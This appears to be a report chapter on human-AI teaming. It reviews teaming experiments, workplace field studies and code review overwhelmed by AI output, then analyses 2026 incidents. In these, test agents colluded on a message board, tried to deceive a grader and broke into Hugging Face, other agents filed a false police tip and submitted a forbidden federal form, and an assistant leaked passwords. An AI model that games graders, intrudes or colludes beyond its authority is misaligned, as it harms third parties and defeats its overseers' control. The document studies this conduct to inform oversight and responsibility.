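These students correctly predicted the outcome of the AI pilot's landings roughly 59 per cent of the time. Sixty per cent of the landings succeeded, so they would have done slightly better by predicting success every time.

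The gap was similar among students who didn't know which pilot was flying, so it probably came from the way the AI system flew. Human pilots tended to steady the ship above the centre and then bring it down. The AI system often landed outside the flags and then slid along the ground into the space between them, which may have looked like a landing going wrong.

The students didn't notice that they were worse at predicting the AI system. Those who had landed the ship more often in practice were more confident of their predictions but no more accurate. This matters for staffing because a company might choose its best operators to supervise the machine that replaces them. If the machine does the job in an unfamiliar way, their skill may make them more confident about what it will do without helping them predict it.

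With a more reliable machine, a larger share of the predicted failures would be false alarms. Suppose a supervisor predicted as well as these students did and watched 1,000 flights, 100 of which were going to fail. The supervisor would foresee 54 of the failures, but would also expect about 346 good flights to fail. If the supervisor stopped every flight they expected to fail, they would make more than six needless interventions for each useful one.

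The participants were students watching a small program that had learned one game, and Kandul and colleagues never told them which of their predictions were right. Practice with feedback might have taught them to recognise the sideways slide. Unlike this program, an agent built on a language model can also describe its plan in words. That should help a supervisor if the description is accurate, but an inaccurate one could mislead them.

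### A synthetic pilot in a crew of three

The best-known experiments that put a machine in a real team role are now mainly of historical interest. In the 2010s, before language models could hold a useful conversation, Nancy Cooke, Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir and colleagues studied crews of three who flew a simulated remotely piloted aircraft and photographed targets on the ground. The navigator planned the route and told the pilot about limits on speed and altitude. The pilot flew the aircraft, and the photographer adjusted the camera and took the pictures. They communicated by text message, and none of them could do the job alone. The photographer needed the pilot to fly at a suitable height and speed, and the pilot needed to know when the photograph was good enough to move on.

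In some crews the pilot was a computer program based on a model of human thinking. In others it was another newcomer, or a member of the research staff who had learned to ask for information and pass it on at the right moment. Crews with the program as pilot performed about as well overall as crews of three newcomers. Crews with the staff member as pilot did better than both.

The synthetic pilot could fly, but it communicated badly. It struggled with ambiguous or carelessly worded messages and was poor at anticipating what its crewmates would need. Crews that included it volunteered less information, and requested less, than all-human crews did. Offering information early was associated with better performance, so the synthetic pilot's failure to do this was a handicap even when it flew well. Whether crew members referred to a synthetic pilot as a person or a thing had no measurable link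 with team performance.

A language model would solve part of this problem because it can understand a misspelt message, but it wouldn't necessarily know when to volunteer a fact. The experiments with the trained pilot suggest that this timing matters more than matching a newcomer's skill, and a crew is a much better place to test it than a private chat.

However, few of the human-AI teams studied in experiments resemble a crew. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 54 experiments that used the term. In 34 of them, one person worked with one AI system, and none combined several people with several AI systems. Seventeen took place in commercial games, such as one in which players cook soup together. In 18, the person's role included accepting or rejecting a recommendation, so the AI system was effectively a tool even though it was described as part of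 a team.

Hughes and Habli sorted the experiments by features such as who leads, how members communicate and how much they depend on each other. They found five main types of team, plus eight experiments that each had a unique combination of features. They doubt that results from one type carry over to another. For instance, a finding about two players in a cooking game may not apply to an emergency department where staff change shifts, answer to different managers and have to keep working together next year. None of the experiments involved negotiation between parties with conflicting aims, which is common in real teams.

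### What the label changes

Employers may hope that simply calling a machine a teammate will bring some of the benefits of teamwork. *What's in a Name?* (Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson, 2026) examined this in three studies. In the first, 751 employees who used AI at least once a week described how they saw it. Those who regarded it as a teammate also tended to credit it with more of a mind. This was only a correlation, so the researchers assigned the label at random in the other two studies.

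In one experiment, 485 students read about a newcomer joining their team, either a person or an AI system, who was called either "support" or a "teammate". On a seven-point scale, they rated the AI system's ability to plan and set goals at 4.68 on average when it was called a "teammate" and 4.35 when it was called "support", a difference that could have been due to chance (p = 0.062). The label made no difference for a human newcomer, perhaps because the students already had a clear idea of what a person can do.

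The last study used a sharper contrast, "tool" versus "teammate", with 505 students. This time, the word "teammate" clearly led students to credit the system with more ability to plan and to feel. Those who thought it better at planning also expected it to be more useful and easier to deal with, and were more willing to work with it. But once the researchers accounted for these beliefs, the word "teammate" lowered all three ratings. They estimated that it raised the usefulness rating by 0.10 points through perceived planning ability and lowered it by 0.27 points in other ways.

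A firm choosing a label needs to know the overall effect, and for two of the three ratings there was no clear one. The split into a gain and a loss is also less certain than it looks, because the students got their labels at random but formed their own beliefs about the system's mind. Something else about them could have shaped both those beliefs and their ratings. Harris-Watson and colleagues recommend milder words such as "support" or "assistant" for present systems. They suggest that "teammate" may make people worry about their jobs, and point to signs of discomfort with the word in Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues (2024), *The Purposeful Presentation of AI Teammates*.

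Calling an AI system a teammate doesn't always lead people to see it as one. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) asked about 150 people to imagine a working day with an AI system that the text presented as either a tool or a teammate. Both groups saw it mainly as a tool. On a scale from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate), the average rating was 28 in the group that read about a tool and 31 in the group that read about a teammate, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

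People who did see the system as a teammate reported a much stronger sense of belonging to a team with it (a correlation of 0.80). This is probably partly because the two scales ask about similar things. The teammate scale includes the statement that the person and the AI "form a social unit", and the cohesion scale includes one that they have a good relationship. Someone who agrees with one will probably agree with the other, whatever the AI system does.

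Experiments with working AI systems are more informative than those with imagined ones, which can't make mistakes or save anyone time. In Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues (2025), *Exploring Trust, Acceptance, and Behavioral Differences*, 778 people did a shared task with a commercial language model that the researchers presented as a tool or as a teammate. Those told it was a teammate trusted it more and wrote to it in a more positive tone. Their earlier experience with AI still helped to predict what they thought of it, so the label didn't erase their existing beliefs.

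Trust and a friendly tone don't guarantee better performance. In *Cracking the Case Together*, Breckner, Schönböck and colleagues (2026) had people solve a mystery in conversation with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People who saw it as a teammate or colleague felt more like part of a team, and their conversations were more collaborative and cheerful, but they weren't necessarily better at solving the mystery. The researchers measured how people saw the model rather than assigning them a view, so a pleasant conversation may have led people to see it as a teammate, instead of the other way round.

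More trust improves decisions only if it leads people to accept correct advice. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues used, people who saw advice rejected about 139 right recommendations and 104 wrong ones in every 1,000 cases. If a friendlier label made them accept 100 more of these without telling right from wrong, it would correct about 57 answers and spoil about 43. This small gain depends on the AI system being right more often than the people it contradicts, and the same increase in trust would make decisions worse where the people are right more often.

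## Field studies of people working with AI agents

In 2024 the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble let researchers randomly choose which staff would work with AI and which with a colleague. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results for 791 people in research and development (R&D) or commercial roles. Each spent a day in an online workshop, working on a real problem facing their business unit. The organisers promised to present the best proposals to the heads of those units.

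Some people worked alone, and others worked in pairs, with one person from R&D and one from the commercial side. About half of the individuals and half of the pairs had an hour's training in prompting a chat system built on GPT-4 and could then use it. Experts who didn't know who had used AI then rated the solutions from 1 to 10. The table shows the gain in quality over people working alone without AI, in standard deviations.

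| | Solutions | Gain in quality | Share rated in the top tenth | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 154 | – | 5.8% | 381 words |
| Pair | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% | 412 words |
| Person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% | 886 words |
| Pair with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% | 925 words |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it, in half the staff time. AI and a colleague seem to have been substitutes for each other. Giving AI to a pair raised quality by only 0.15, which could have been due to chance (p = 0.24), and giving a colleague to someone with AI raised it by 0.02. Pairs with AI produced the largest share of top solutions, but their lead over pairs without AI could also have been due to chance (p = 0.19).

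AI also seems to have supplied some of the knowledge that a colleague from another department would bring. Among people working alone without AI, R&D staff leaned towards technical solutions and commercial staff towards marketable ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. For staff who didn't usually develop products, AI raised the quality of solo work by 0.32, while working in pairs without AI made almost no difference.

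AI more than doubled the length of answers, but Dell'Acqua and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that evaluators simply liked longer ones. Among people without AI, longer solutions didn't earn higher marks. People with AI were also ahead at an earlier stage, when everyone listed five ideas before choosing one to develop.

AI users were worse at choosing the best of their five ideas. They picked it only about 37 per cent of the time, while pairs without AI picked it about half the time. Picking at random would give 20 per cent. AI users still ended up with better ideas, because all five tended to be better. The researchers suggest that the system may have praised ideas too readily, or that people understood ideas less well when they hadn't worked them out themselves.

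Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that AI can act as a "cybernetic teammate", partly because people who used it reported feeling more enthusiastic and less anxious. One day with new software is too short to show whether those feelings last. By the definitions used here the system was a tool, since it answered when prompted and people decided what to submit, though many submitted text in which the AI had written more than three-quarters of the sentences. Nobody tested the AI alone, so the experiment is evidence of human augmentation but can't show whether there was human-AI synergy.

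### Sharing a page with an agent

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested an agent that could act without a prompt from its user. They recruited 2,234 people in the United States through the research website Prolific and gave them 40 minutes to make adverts for a think tank's annual report. Each person worked with either another recruit or an agent built on GPT-4o. Every ten seconds, the software running the agent prompted it to send a message, rewrite the advert, choose or generate a picture, or wait. Only a person could submit the finished advert. The researchers didn't tell people what kind of partner they had until the end, but 94.5 per cent of those working with the agent recognised it as AI.

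People with an AI partner submitted 50 per cent more adverts each than people with a human partner. At those rates, a human pair still submitted more in total, with four adverts for every three from one person with the agent. The experiment had no group of people working alone, who might have submitted just as many as people with the agent. It therefore can't separate the effect of the agent's help from the effect of the time that two strangers spent agreeing with each other.

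The agent changed what people spent their time on. People working with it sent 56 per cent more messages than people in human pairs but made 73 per cent fewer direct edits to the text. More of their messages were about the task, such as a request for a picture of a professional-looking person at a desk, while human pairs apologised for coffee breaks and discussed whether blue or green would look better. The agent did 58 per cent of the writing, whereas the average share in a human pair is by definition 50 per cent. People let the agent do more after they praised its work.

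Separate raters scored the adverts on seven-point scales. Those made with the agent scored 0.32 points higher for text and 0.14 points lower for images, and their wording was more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the adverts on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. They found no detectable difference between the two kinds of team in clicks, cost per click or the time people spent reading the report. They estimate that better text alone raised the click rate by about 1 per cent. Since the click rate was about 0.14 per cent, that is one or two extra clicks for every 100,000 times an advert appeared.

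Ju and Aral also recommend talking to an AI partner mainly about the task, because people who did so made better adverts. The evidence for this advice is weaker, since people chose how to talk to the AI. Ju and Aral acknowledge that people who are comfortable with AI may both give clearer instructions and make better adverts for other reasons. The link with output was also small. They estimate that someone who wrote only about the task would submit about half an advert more than someone who never mentioned it.

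The adverts ran in the real world, but the people who made them were strangers who would never work together again. Even so, human pairs who sent more friendly messages tended to have higher output, and such messages probably matter more among colleagues who have to get along for years.

### An agent in the team's chat

Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied people who had to go on working together. A large technology company placed an agent, which the paper calls Team Agent, in more than 20 of its teams over five months. The researchers work for Google Research and Google DeepMind and include the agent's developers, but the interviewers had no part in building it. They spoke to 17 users in 11 teams, most of them software engineers, who had used the agent for between a week and five months.

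Team Agent had its own account, as an employee would, and each team decided which chats, documents and lists of software bugs it could see. It answered questions and, without being asked, also reported bugs, scheduled meetings, started documents and sent people private advice about how they were speaking to one another.

Some of what the agent did was useful. When a technical lead asked about design documents, the agent found one that an engineer had posted a month earlier and everyone had missed, and the lead approved it. It also persuaded two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel to move to a side thread. It found a bug using an approach that one user thought no human would have tried.

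But it didn't distinguish the documents that mattered from the rest. It treated old notes as current and earlier drafts as contradictions, and one team arrived in the morning to many comments about errors that didn't exist. It turned casual brainstorming into documents that nobody opened. It tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, apparently because he or she was on the team, though no engineer would have expected a vice-president to fix them.

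The agent also shared a link to an unfinished poster that its author wasn't ready to show anyone. The agent had permission to open the poster because it was in the team's folder. It could make all of these mistakes without exceeding its authorised scope. The teams had unwritten rules about how to use the access they gave each other, and a list of permissions doesn't include those rules.

Stricter permissions solve only part of the problem. To protect privacy, the developers stopped the agent from using information from one-to-one conversations when it acted in a group chat. One user then found it less helpful than a good project manager, who can take account of something said in confidence without repeating it. Another pointed out that even engineers can't always tell which information they may share widely.

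The agent also affected how people dealt with each other. When it replied to a request for help, colleagues assumed someone was handling the problem and stayed silent, even if the reply was useless. When it mistook a lively discussion for a conflict and proposed that two colleagues meet, one of them had to decline a meeting neither wanted. Some people felt watched. One had moved conversations about hiring to a chat without the agent, and another suspected the team was using its main chat less.

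Users were unsure where the agent stood in the hierarchy. One compared it to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. Several objected to an agent correcting their behaviour, which they saw as a manager's job, while others wanted it to challenge them more. After an engineering lead told it in public to stop talking, it sent a private message asking for such feedback to be given privately "as a team member". The lead was impressed and showed everyone the message. A user in another team, who had received a complaint about a sarcastic joke, would probably have reacted less favourably.

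Users who had chosen to try the agent were more patient with its mistakes than those who felt it was imposed on them. Some teams treated it like a new employee and started it on small jobs in their own chat, where mistakes were easy to correct. This is close to Karnofsky's idea of relaxing review in one domain at a time. But the agent could be very good at debugging and very bad at basic manners, whereas a junior colleague who is excellent at debugging has usually learned manners too.

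The interviews are good evidence that these problems occur, but not of how common they are. The researchers chose people with a range of opinions, relied on what they said, and didn't measure whether the teams got more done. The company was also unusually keen on AI, so people elsewhere might be less tolerant or give an agent less to do.

### More code than people can read

Software companies keep detailed records of who wrote and checked each change, which makes it easier to measure how agents affect output. Developers submit a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose managers had told them to use AI to double their output. The number of pull requests rose to 2.09 times its earlier level.

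Human review didn't keep up with the doubling in pull requests. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. If those shares apply to the same period as the doubling, then people reviewed 89 of every 100 pull requests before, and about 142 of the 209 that replaced them. People would then have been reviewing about 60 per cent more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed would have risen about sixfold, from 11 to 67.

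Suppose ten developers can each spare four hours a week for reviewing, and a review takes half an hour. Together they can review 80 changes a week, which is enough if they write 70. If AI doubles their output to 140, they can let 60 more changes pile up every week, cut each review to 17 minutes, or merge more than four in ten changes without review. They could also use some of the time AI saves them to do more reviews, but that would reduce the saving.

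The company that He and colleagues studied mostly chose to leave changes unread, and there is little sign that its reviewers hurried. After adjusting for size, pull requests written with AI received about 9 per cent more human comments than others and took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to acceptance. They were also larger, with a median of 66 changed lines against 41, so developers hadn't reached the target merely by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

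Quality didn't obviously collapse either. Developers sometimes *revert* (undo) a change, usually because it caused trouble. At the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, each developer averaged 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests, so a smaller share of changes was reverted. This is encouraging, but people revert only the mistakes they notice, and they may notice fewer when fewer people read the code.

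Developers disagree about how much people should review AI-written code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes some who see human review as the obstacle to the productivity AI promised, and others who want people involved and accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM holds an extreme version of the first view and instructs its agents that people must not review their code. Other developers would have people review only certain kinds of change, much as the delivery firm in the earlier example required consent only for its riskiest decisions.

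Developers can produce much more code with AI without finishing as much more software. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* cites research in which AI shifted developers' effort into review instead of making them more productive. Even where review keeps pace, Amdahl's law limits the gain. If writing code is a third of the work behind a release and becomes three times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before, releases rise by only about 29 per cent. The rest includes review, deciding what to build and finding out whether it works.

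### Mostly delegation

In these studies, people mainly delegated. They told the AI system what they wanted, let it do a piece of work, and then accepted, corrected or ignored the result. Ju and Aral's recruits wrote more instructions and less text, and the developers submitted far more code than they could have typed. Delegation differs from ordinary tool use because the person no longer guides each step, and from teamwork because the person and the AI system rarely decide together what the goal is or who does what.

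An AI system that writes code acts as an agent rather than a tool when nobody reads its changes before they are accepted. At the company He and colleagues studied, a third of pull requests had no human reviewer, but the developers who submitted them may have read the code first, so the share of changes nobody read could be much lower.

Team Agent fits least well, since much of what it did was work that nobody had delegated. Qadri and colleagues think "tool" and "teammate" are both misleading here, because "tool" suggests that a company can leave its organisation as it is, and "teammate" suggests that the agent has the same obligations as everyone else. They prefer "non-human organizational actor". The National Academies committee would probably call Team Agent a teammate because it had a role and some autonomy, but a bad one because it had very little common ground with the others. Both views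 lead to similar practical advice: a team should agree on what the agent may do before it starts, and give it more freedom only as it proves itself.

The field data can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of whatever else a company changes at the same time. The developers studied by He and colleagues got AI and an order to double their output, and some of them might have written more code with the order alone. Developers also choose which jobs to give an agent. If they keep the difficult ones for themselves, the agent's work will look better than it would if a manager assigned jobs at random.

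The records also don't show why people leave work unchecked. They may have learned which changes are safe to ignore, or they may have run out of time. Human review falls by the same amount in both cases, and for a while the number of reverts may be the same too. A company could find out by having an experienced developer carefully read a random sample of the unreviewed changes each month and count the serious mistakes.

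## Cases in which autonomous agents exceeded their instructions, and who answers for them

Team Agent's worst mistakes embarrassed a few colleagues and wasted some of their time. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had asked them to.

Such cases test how far the idea of AI as a tool can explain events. It helps to ask whether a person ordered the act, whether a correct set-up would have prevented it, and whether the system itself chose the intermediate goal it pursued to complete its task. If a driver presses the wrong pedal or a garage fits bad brakes, you can explain the crash without calling the car an agent, but that is harder if the car picked a destination no person had in mind.

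### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent software with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve data called a flag. The instructions allowed no other method. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

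Some of the tasks were probably impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI counted 198 tasks out of 898 that none of its models had ever solved.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI, reconstructs how agents improvised a message board. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave text in a software store that all the agents shared, and it posted a request for help. Other agents found the request and replied. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and about 1,200 agents eventually used the board.

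The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the grader would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version made no such check and would have accepted their answers from the start.

On 10 July one agent found working login details for Hugging Face accounts on the public internet and posted them on the board. The next day agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 joined in, dividing the work among themselves. They ran commands on dozens of servers and copied four private collections of code. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped running, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI didn't connect the break-in with its own agents until 20 July.

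METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. An AI system classified the written reasoning of 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour. The main stated purpose was understanding the grader for about 60 per cent of them, and finding solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30 per cent. METR's staff had no time to check the classification carefully, and an agent's stated purpose for a step may not be the whole cause of it. OpenAI's technical report emphasises the search for solutions more than METR does. The two purposes overlap, since a record of another agent's successful run might reveal both a solution and how the grader worked.

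METR's evidence contradicts Fortune's (2026) report in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another accepted that the break-in was out of scope, but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. At least one agent refused to take part. METR found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person or reporting the misconduct outside the group, but it found none that did.

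### Negligence by the operator

Much of this resembles an accident with badly guarded equipment. OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the run did not need to stop.

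On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the shared software store, and it stopped working. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The repair also erased an earlier message board. Those in charge of the repair hadn't understood what the messages between agents meant.

The impossible tasks made matters worse. They made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so a task that no model had ever solved was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. If OpenAI had removed those tasks, or given agents a way to report that a task couldn't be done, most of the agents that looked for another way to pass would have had much less reason to do so.

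OpenAI also tested what its normal safeguards would have done. Its products' instructions and harness could reduce the tendency to break into outside systems more than a hundredfold, and a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments, but the results support the view that better precautions could have prevented the break-in.

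### Goals that nobody set

Negligence explains why nothing stopped the agents, but not why they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had told them to retrieve a flag by a particular method. The task was impossible, so they tried to get a passing score by deceiving the grader. They broke into the company because it might hold records that would help them learn how the grader worked. A person had set only the original task, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what followed as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

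The test in *Discovering Agents* supports the same conclusion. Many of the agents could calculate their flags within hours but kept working because they expected the grader to reject those flags. They would probably have stopped if they had learned that the grader would accept them, which would mean their choices depended on the consequences they expected.

The agents also gave one another goals. METR estimates that one coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that traced back to that coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. One reasoned that the sacrifice was rational because its chances of success were already close to nothing. When another agent hesitated because it had no authority to damage a real company's systems, a fellow agent posted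 "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI traces some of this behaviour to reinforcement learning. One agent in training had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original and copied it, and training rewarded the result. Such probing became more common during at least one of the training runs behind the model that led the break-in. OpenAI had also trained that model to be persistent and to collaborate. Nobody set the goal of getting into Hugging Face, but training had rewarded the pursuit of similar goals.

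According to The Decoder, METR thinks independent inquiries should examine whether particular training runs reinforced a misbehaviour. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded that question, so the evidence about training comes only from OpenAI.

The two readings are compatible. Calling the agents badly guarded tools identifies who could have prevented the break-in, but it doesn't explain why they chose that victim, which depended on what they had found and inferred.

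### Other cases from 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that it had set up incorrectly. The models were presumably instructed to carry out attacks, but not on those organisations. Viewing AI as a tool explains this case better than the Hugging Face one, because a correct set-up would have kept the attacks inside the test.

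In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal, but the case became public only in September. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* describes the incident as an agent hacking a national healthcare database while conducting research. Research doesn't normally require a break-in, so the agent apparently chose this as a means to its task. The article adds that all the documented cases lacked monitoring and controls.

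The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August that it had found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. Nobody had approved these actions, so the agents exceeded their instructions, but the count doesn't establish who is responsible.

In September OpenAI shelved the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, the *Wall Street Journal* reported. OpenAI evidently didn't think it could fix this tendency just by tightening the model's permissions, which would have been much less drastic than giving up the release.

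Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, reports that Anthropic disclosed more cases on 9 October, in which its agents sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying, and submitted a federal form after being told not to. The account is second-hand, so some details may be wrong. If it is accurate, submitting the form was a more serious failure than doing something nobody had asked for, because a person had explicitly forbidden it.

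Other incidents can be explained with little reference to agency. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes an engineer who asked a coding assistant to check some proposed changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a file containing both the access key it needed and production passwords. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant passed the whole file to an outside AI service. When the file was missing from a new copy of the project, the assistant searched more widely and exposed more passwords. In a second case, an assistant couldn't open some internal pages, so the employee using it asked whether another kind of connection would get round the restriction, and it did. NordLayer, a security company, supplied both stories.

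| Case | Did a person order the act? | Would a correct set-up have prevented it? | Did the system choose the intermediate goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No | Probably, at several points | Yes |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Attacks, presumably, but not on them | Yes | Unclear |
| Medicare portal | No | Probably | Apparently |
| UK institute's 19 actions | No | Unclear | Unclear |
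| GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Doubtful | Probably |
| Federal form | No, a person had forbidden it | Probably | Unclear |
| Leaked passwords | Partly | Yes | Only in the wider search |
| Way round the restriction | Yes | Probably | No |

The second question distinguishes the cases poorly, because with hindsight you can nearly always describe a precaution that would have worked, such as unplugging the machine. It is more useful for deciding who was careless than for deciding whether something is a tool. The third question better distinguishes the Hugging Face break-in from the employee's workaround, but outsiders can answer it least often.

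### How often agents do this

Case reports can prove that something happens but not how often, because nobody knows how many times agents did similar work without trouble, or how many companies didn't disclose incidents. Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, has listed 59 publicly reported cases between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median delay before disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully explained the root cause in only 24 per cent of the cases and named the exact model and version in 12 per cent.

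Surveys have a different weakness. Cross cites one by Salt Security in which nearly half of security and technology professionals said they knew or suspected that an agent had taken an unauthorised action in the past year. That figure combines suspected and confirmed cases, and it counts a company with one incident the same as a company with a thousand.

The UK institute's figures are more useful because they include the number of runs. If each of the 19 actions came from a different run, about 16 per cent of runs contained one. Allowing only for sampling error, the true rate could be roughly 10 to 23 per cent. This rate comes from one set of tests, and agents that arrange meetings or pay invoices may behave quite differently.

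The OpenAI incident shows that how often agents misbehave can depend heavily on conditions. If "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, no more than about 6 per cent of them used the message board. But METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90 per cent of them joined the attack. A company that tested its agents one at a time, on tasks with solutions, might see almost none of this behaviour.

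Running many agents also limits what a safeguard can achieve. Suppose 5 per cent of agents would try to break out of a test, and better instructions reduce that a hundredfold, to 0.05 per cent. Among 20,000 agents, about ten would still try. If the agents can share what they find, one success may allow all the others to break out too.

### One supervisor, hundreds of agents

Human-AI teaming depends on whether people can follow what the AI is doing. The OpenAI agents sent over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, so someone reading around the clock would have had roughly six seconds for each. A supervisor who checked each of the 700 agents in the attack just once in an eight-hour shift would have had 41 seconds per agent. Bainbridge's operators struggled to take over even a single plant that they had only been watching.

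The agents worked together in ways that Klein and colleagues recommend for machine teammates. They specialised, used agreed words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with one another, and sometimes passed on their notes before their time ran out. They often failed to coordinate, and one complained that another had ignored its requests to pause. Still, they had some common ground with one another, but almost none with the people responsible for them.

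A supervisor can use AI to read what the agents write, as METR's researchers did. They used around $400,000 worth of computing credits to analyse about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long or close to it. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. It made errors that the researchers didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

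In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that even the first reviewer's account might overstate the problem, because other agents had approved the submission. A human supervisor who relied on these reviewers could have mistaken the agents' approval for permission.

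Some decisions are easier to make about the whole group of agents than about each one. A company can limit how many agents run at once, deny them shared storage, and give one person the authority to stop them all. That person also needs to know when to stop them. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff found the cause of the alert and still let the run continue.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias thought this was fair only if that person had enough control over the machine, which requires the ability to predict and change its behaviour. But a machine that learns from experience may follow rules that nobody wrote or can predict. Its maker and operator then have too little control to deserve the blame, and the machine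 can't be blamed either. Society could give up such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility no longer cover them.

The argument is strongest if responsibility requires someone to foresee the particular act. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that agents would break into Hugging Face on 11 July. But people are often responsible for harm when they could foresee only its general kind, as when someone lets a dog with a history of biting run loose without knowing whom it will bite. By July, OpenAI had seen its agents communicate without permission, reach the internet and take over part of its own systems.

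Matthias's responsibility gap is more plausible the first time an agent does something unexpected than the fifth. On 8 May an agent trying to complete a spreadsheet needed files it couldn't reach, and it tried to get out onto the internet through the shared software store. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. It would be harsh to blame whoever prepared the spreadsheet, although researchers had known for a decade that AI systems sometimes find unintended ways to earn a reward.

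Another problem in the Hugging Face case is that too many people were partly responsible. Some trained a model that was rewarded for getting round obstacles, some ran it with reduced safeguards, and some let it continue after an alert. Others had left their login details where anyone could find them. An organisation can prevent this by deciding beforehand who has to stop a run and who answers for failing to.

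### People as handlers

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) proposes that people who work with autonomous systems in medicine or war should think of themselves as handlers, like those of working dogs, rather than as "users" or "deployers". The comparison is meant to make responsibility traceable. A handler can't foresee everything a dog will do, but must understand its abilities and limits and judge when relying on it is safe. Wood's proposal is a reply to Matthias, since a person can take responsibility for working with something partly unpredictable.

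Wood also wants handlers to be precise about trust. He draws on work by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that the words people use about trust fall into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The first two concern performance and the last two morals. A weapons system that always found and hit enemy vehicles but took no account of nearby civilians would deserve trust in its performance but not in its restraint. Likewise, the model that led the break-in was persistent, but OpenAI could not tell from this whether it would respect a boundary.

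Wood accepts that the comparison fails in places and treats it as a starting point, removing whatever doesn't fit. The most obvious difference is scale. A handler usually works with one dog, often within sight, and no handler has 700. AI agents can also pass one another detailed orders while the people responsible for them are asleep, which dogs can't do. And every copy of an AI model can share the same fault, so a weakness that would be confined to one dog can appear in thousands of places on the same day.

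Unlike a dog's handler, who can't read the dog's thoughts, METR could read what the agents had written before they acted. This advantage helps only if the writing is a reasonably accurate guide to the agents' behaviour and somebody reads it in time.

Wood eventually wants people to see these systems as collaborators in complex tasks rather than as tools. Having a handler is attractive because it makes responsibility clear, and this shift could blur that responsibility unless one person still answers for the whole team, as a commander does for a military unit.

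### What the law already does

Courts can make someone pay for harm without deciding whether anyone deserves moral blame. Under *strict liability*, many legal systems hold the keeper of an animal liable for at least some of the harm it does, even if the keeper was careful. This closes the practical part of Matthias's gap, because the victim gets compensation even if nobody could have predicted the act.

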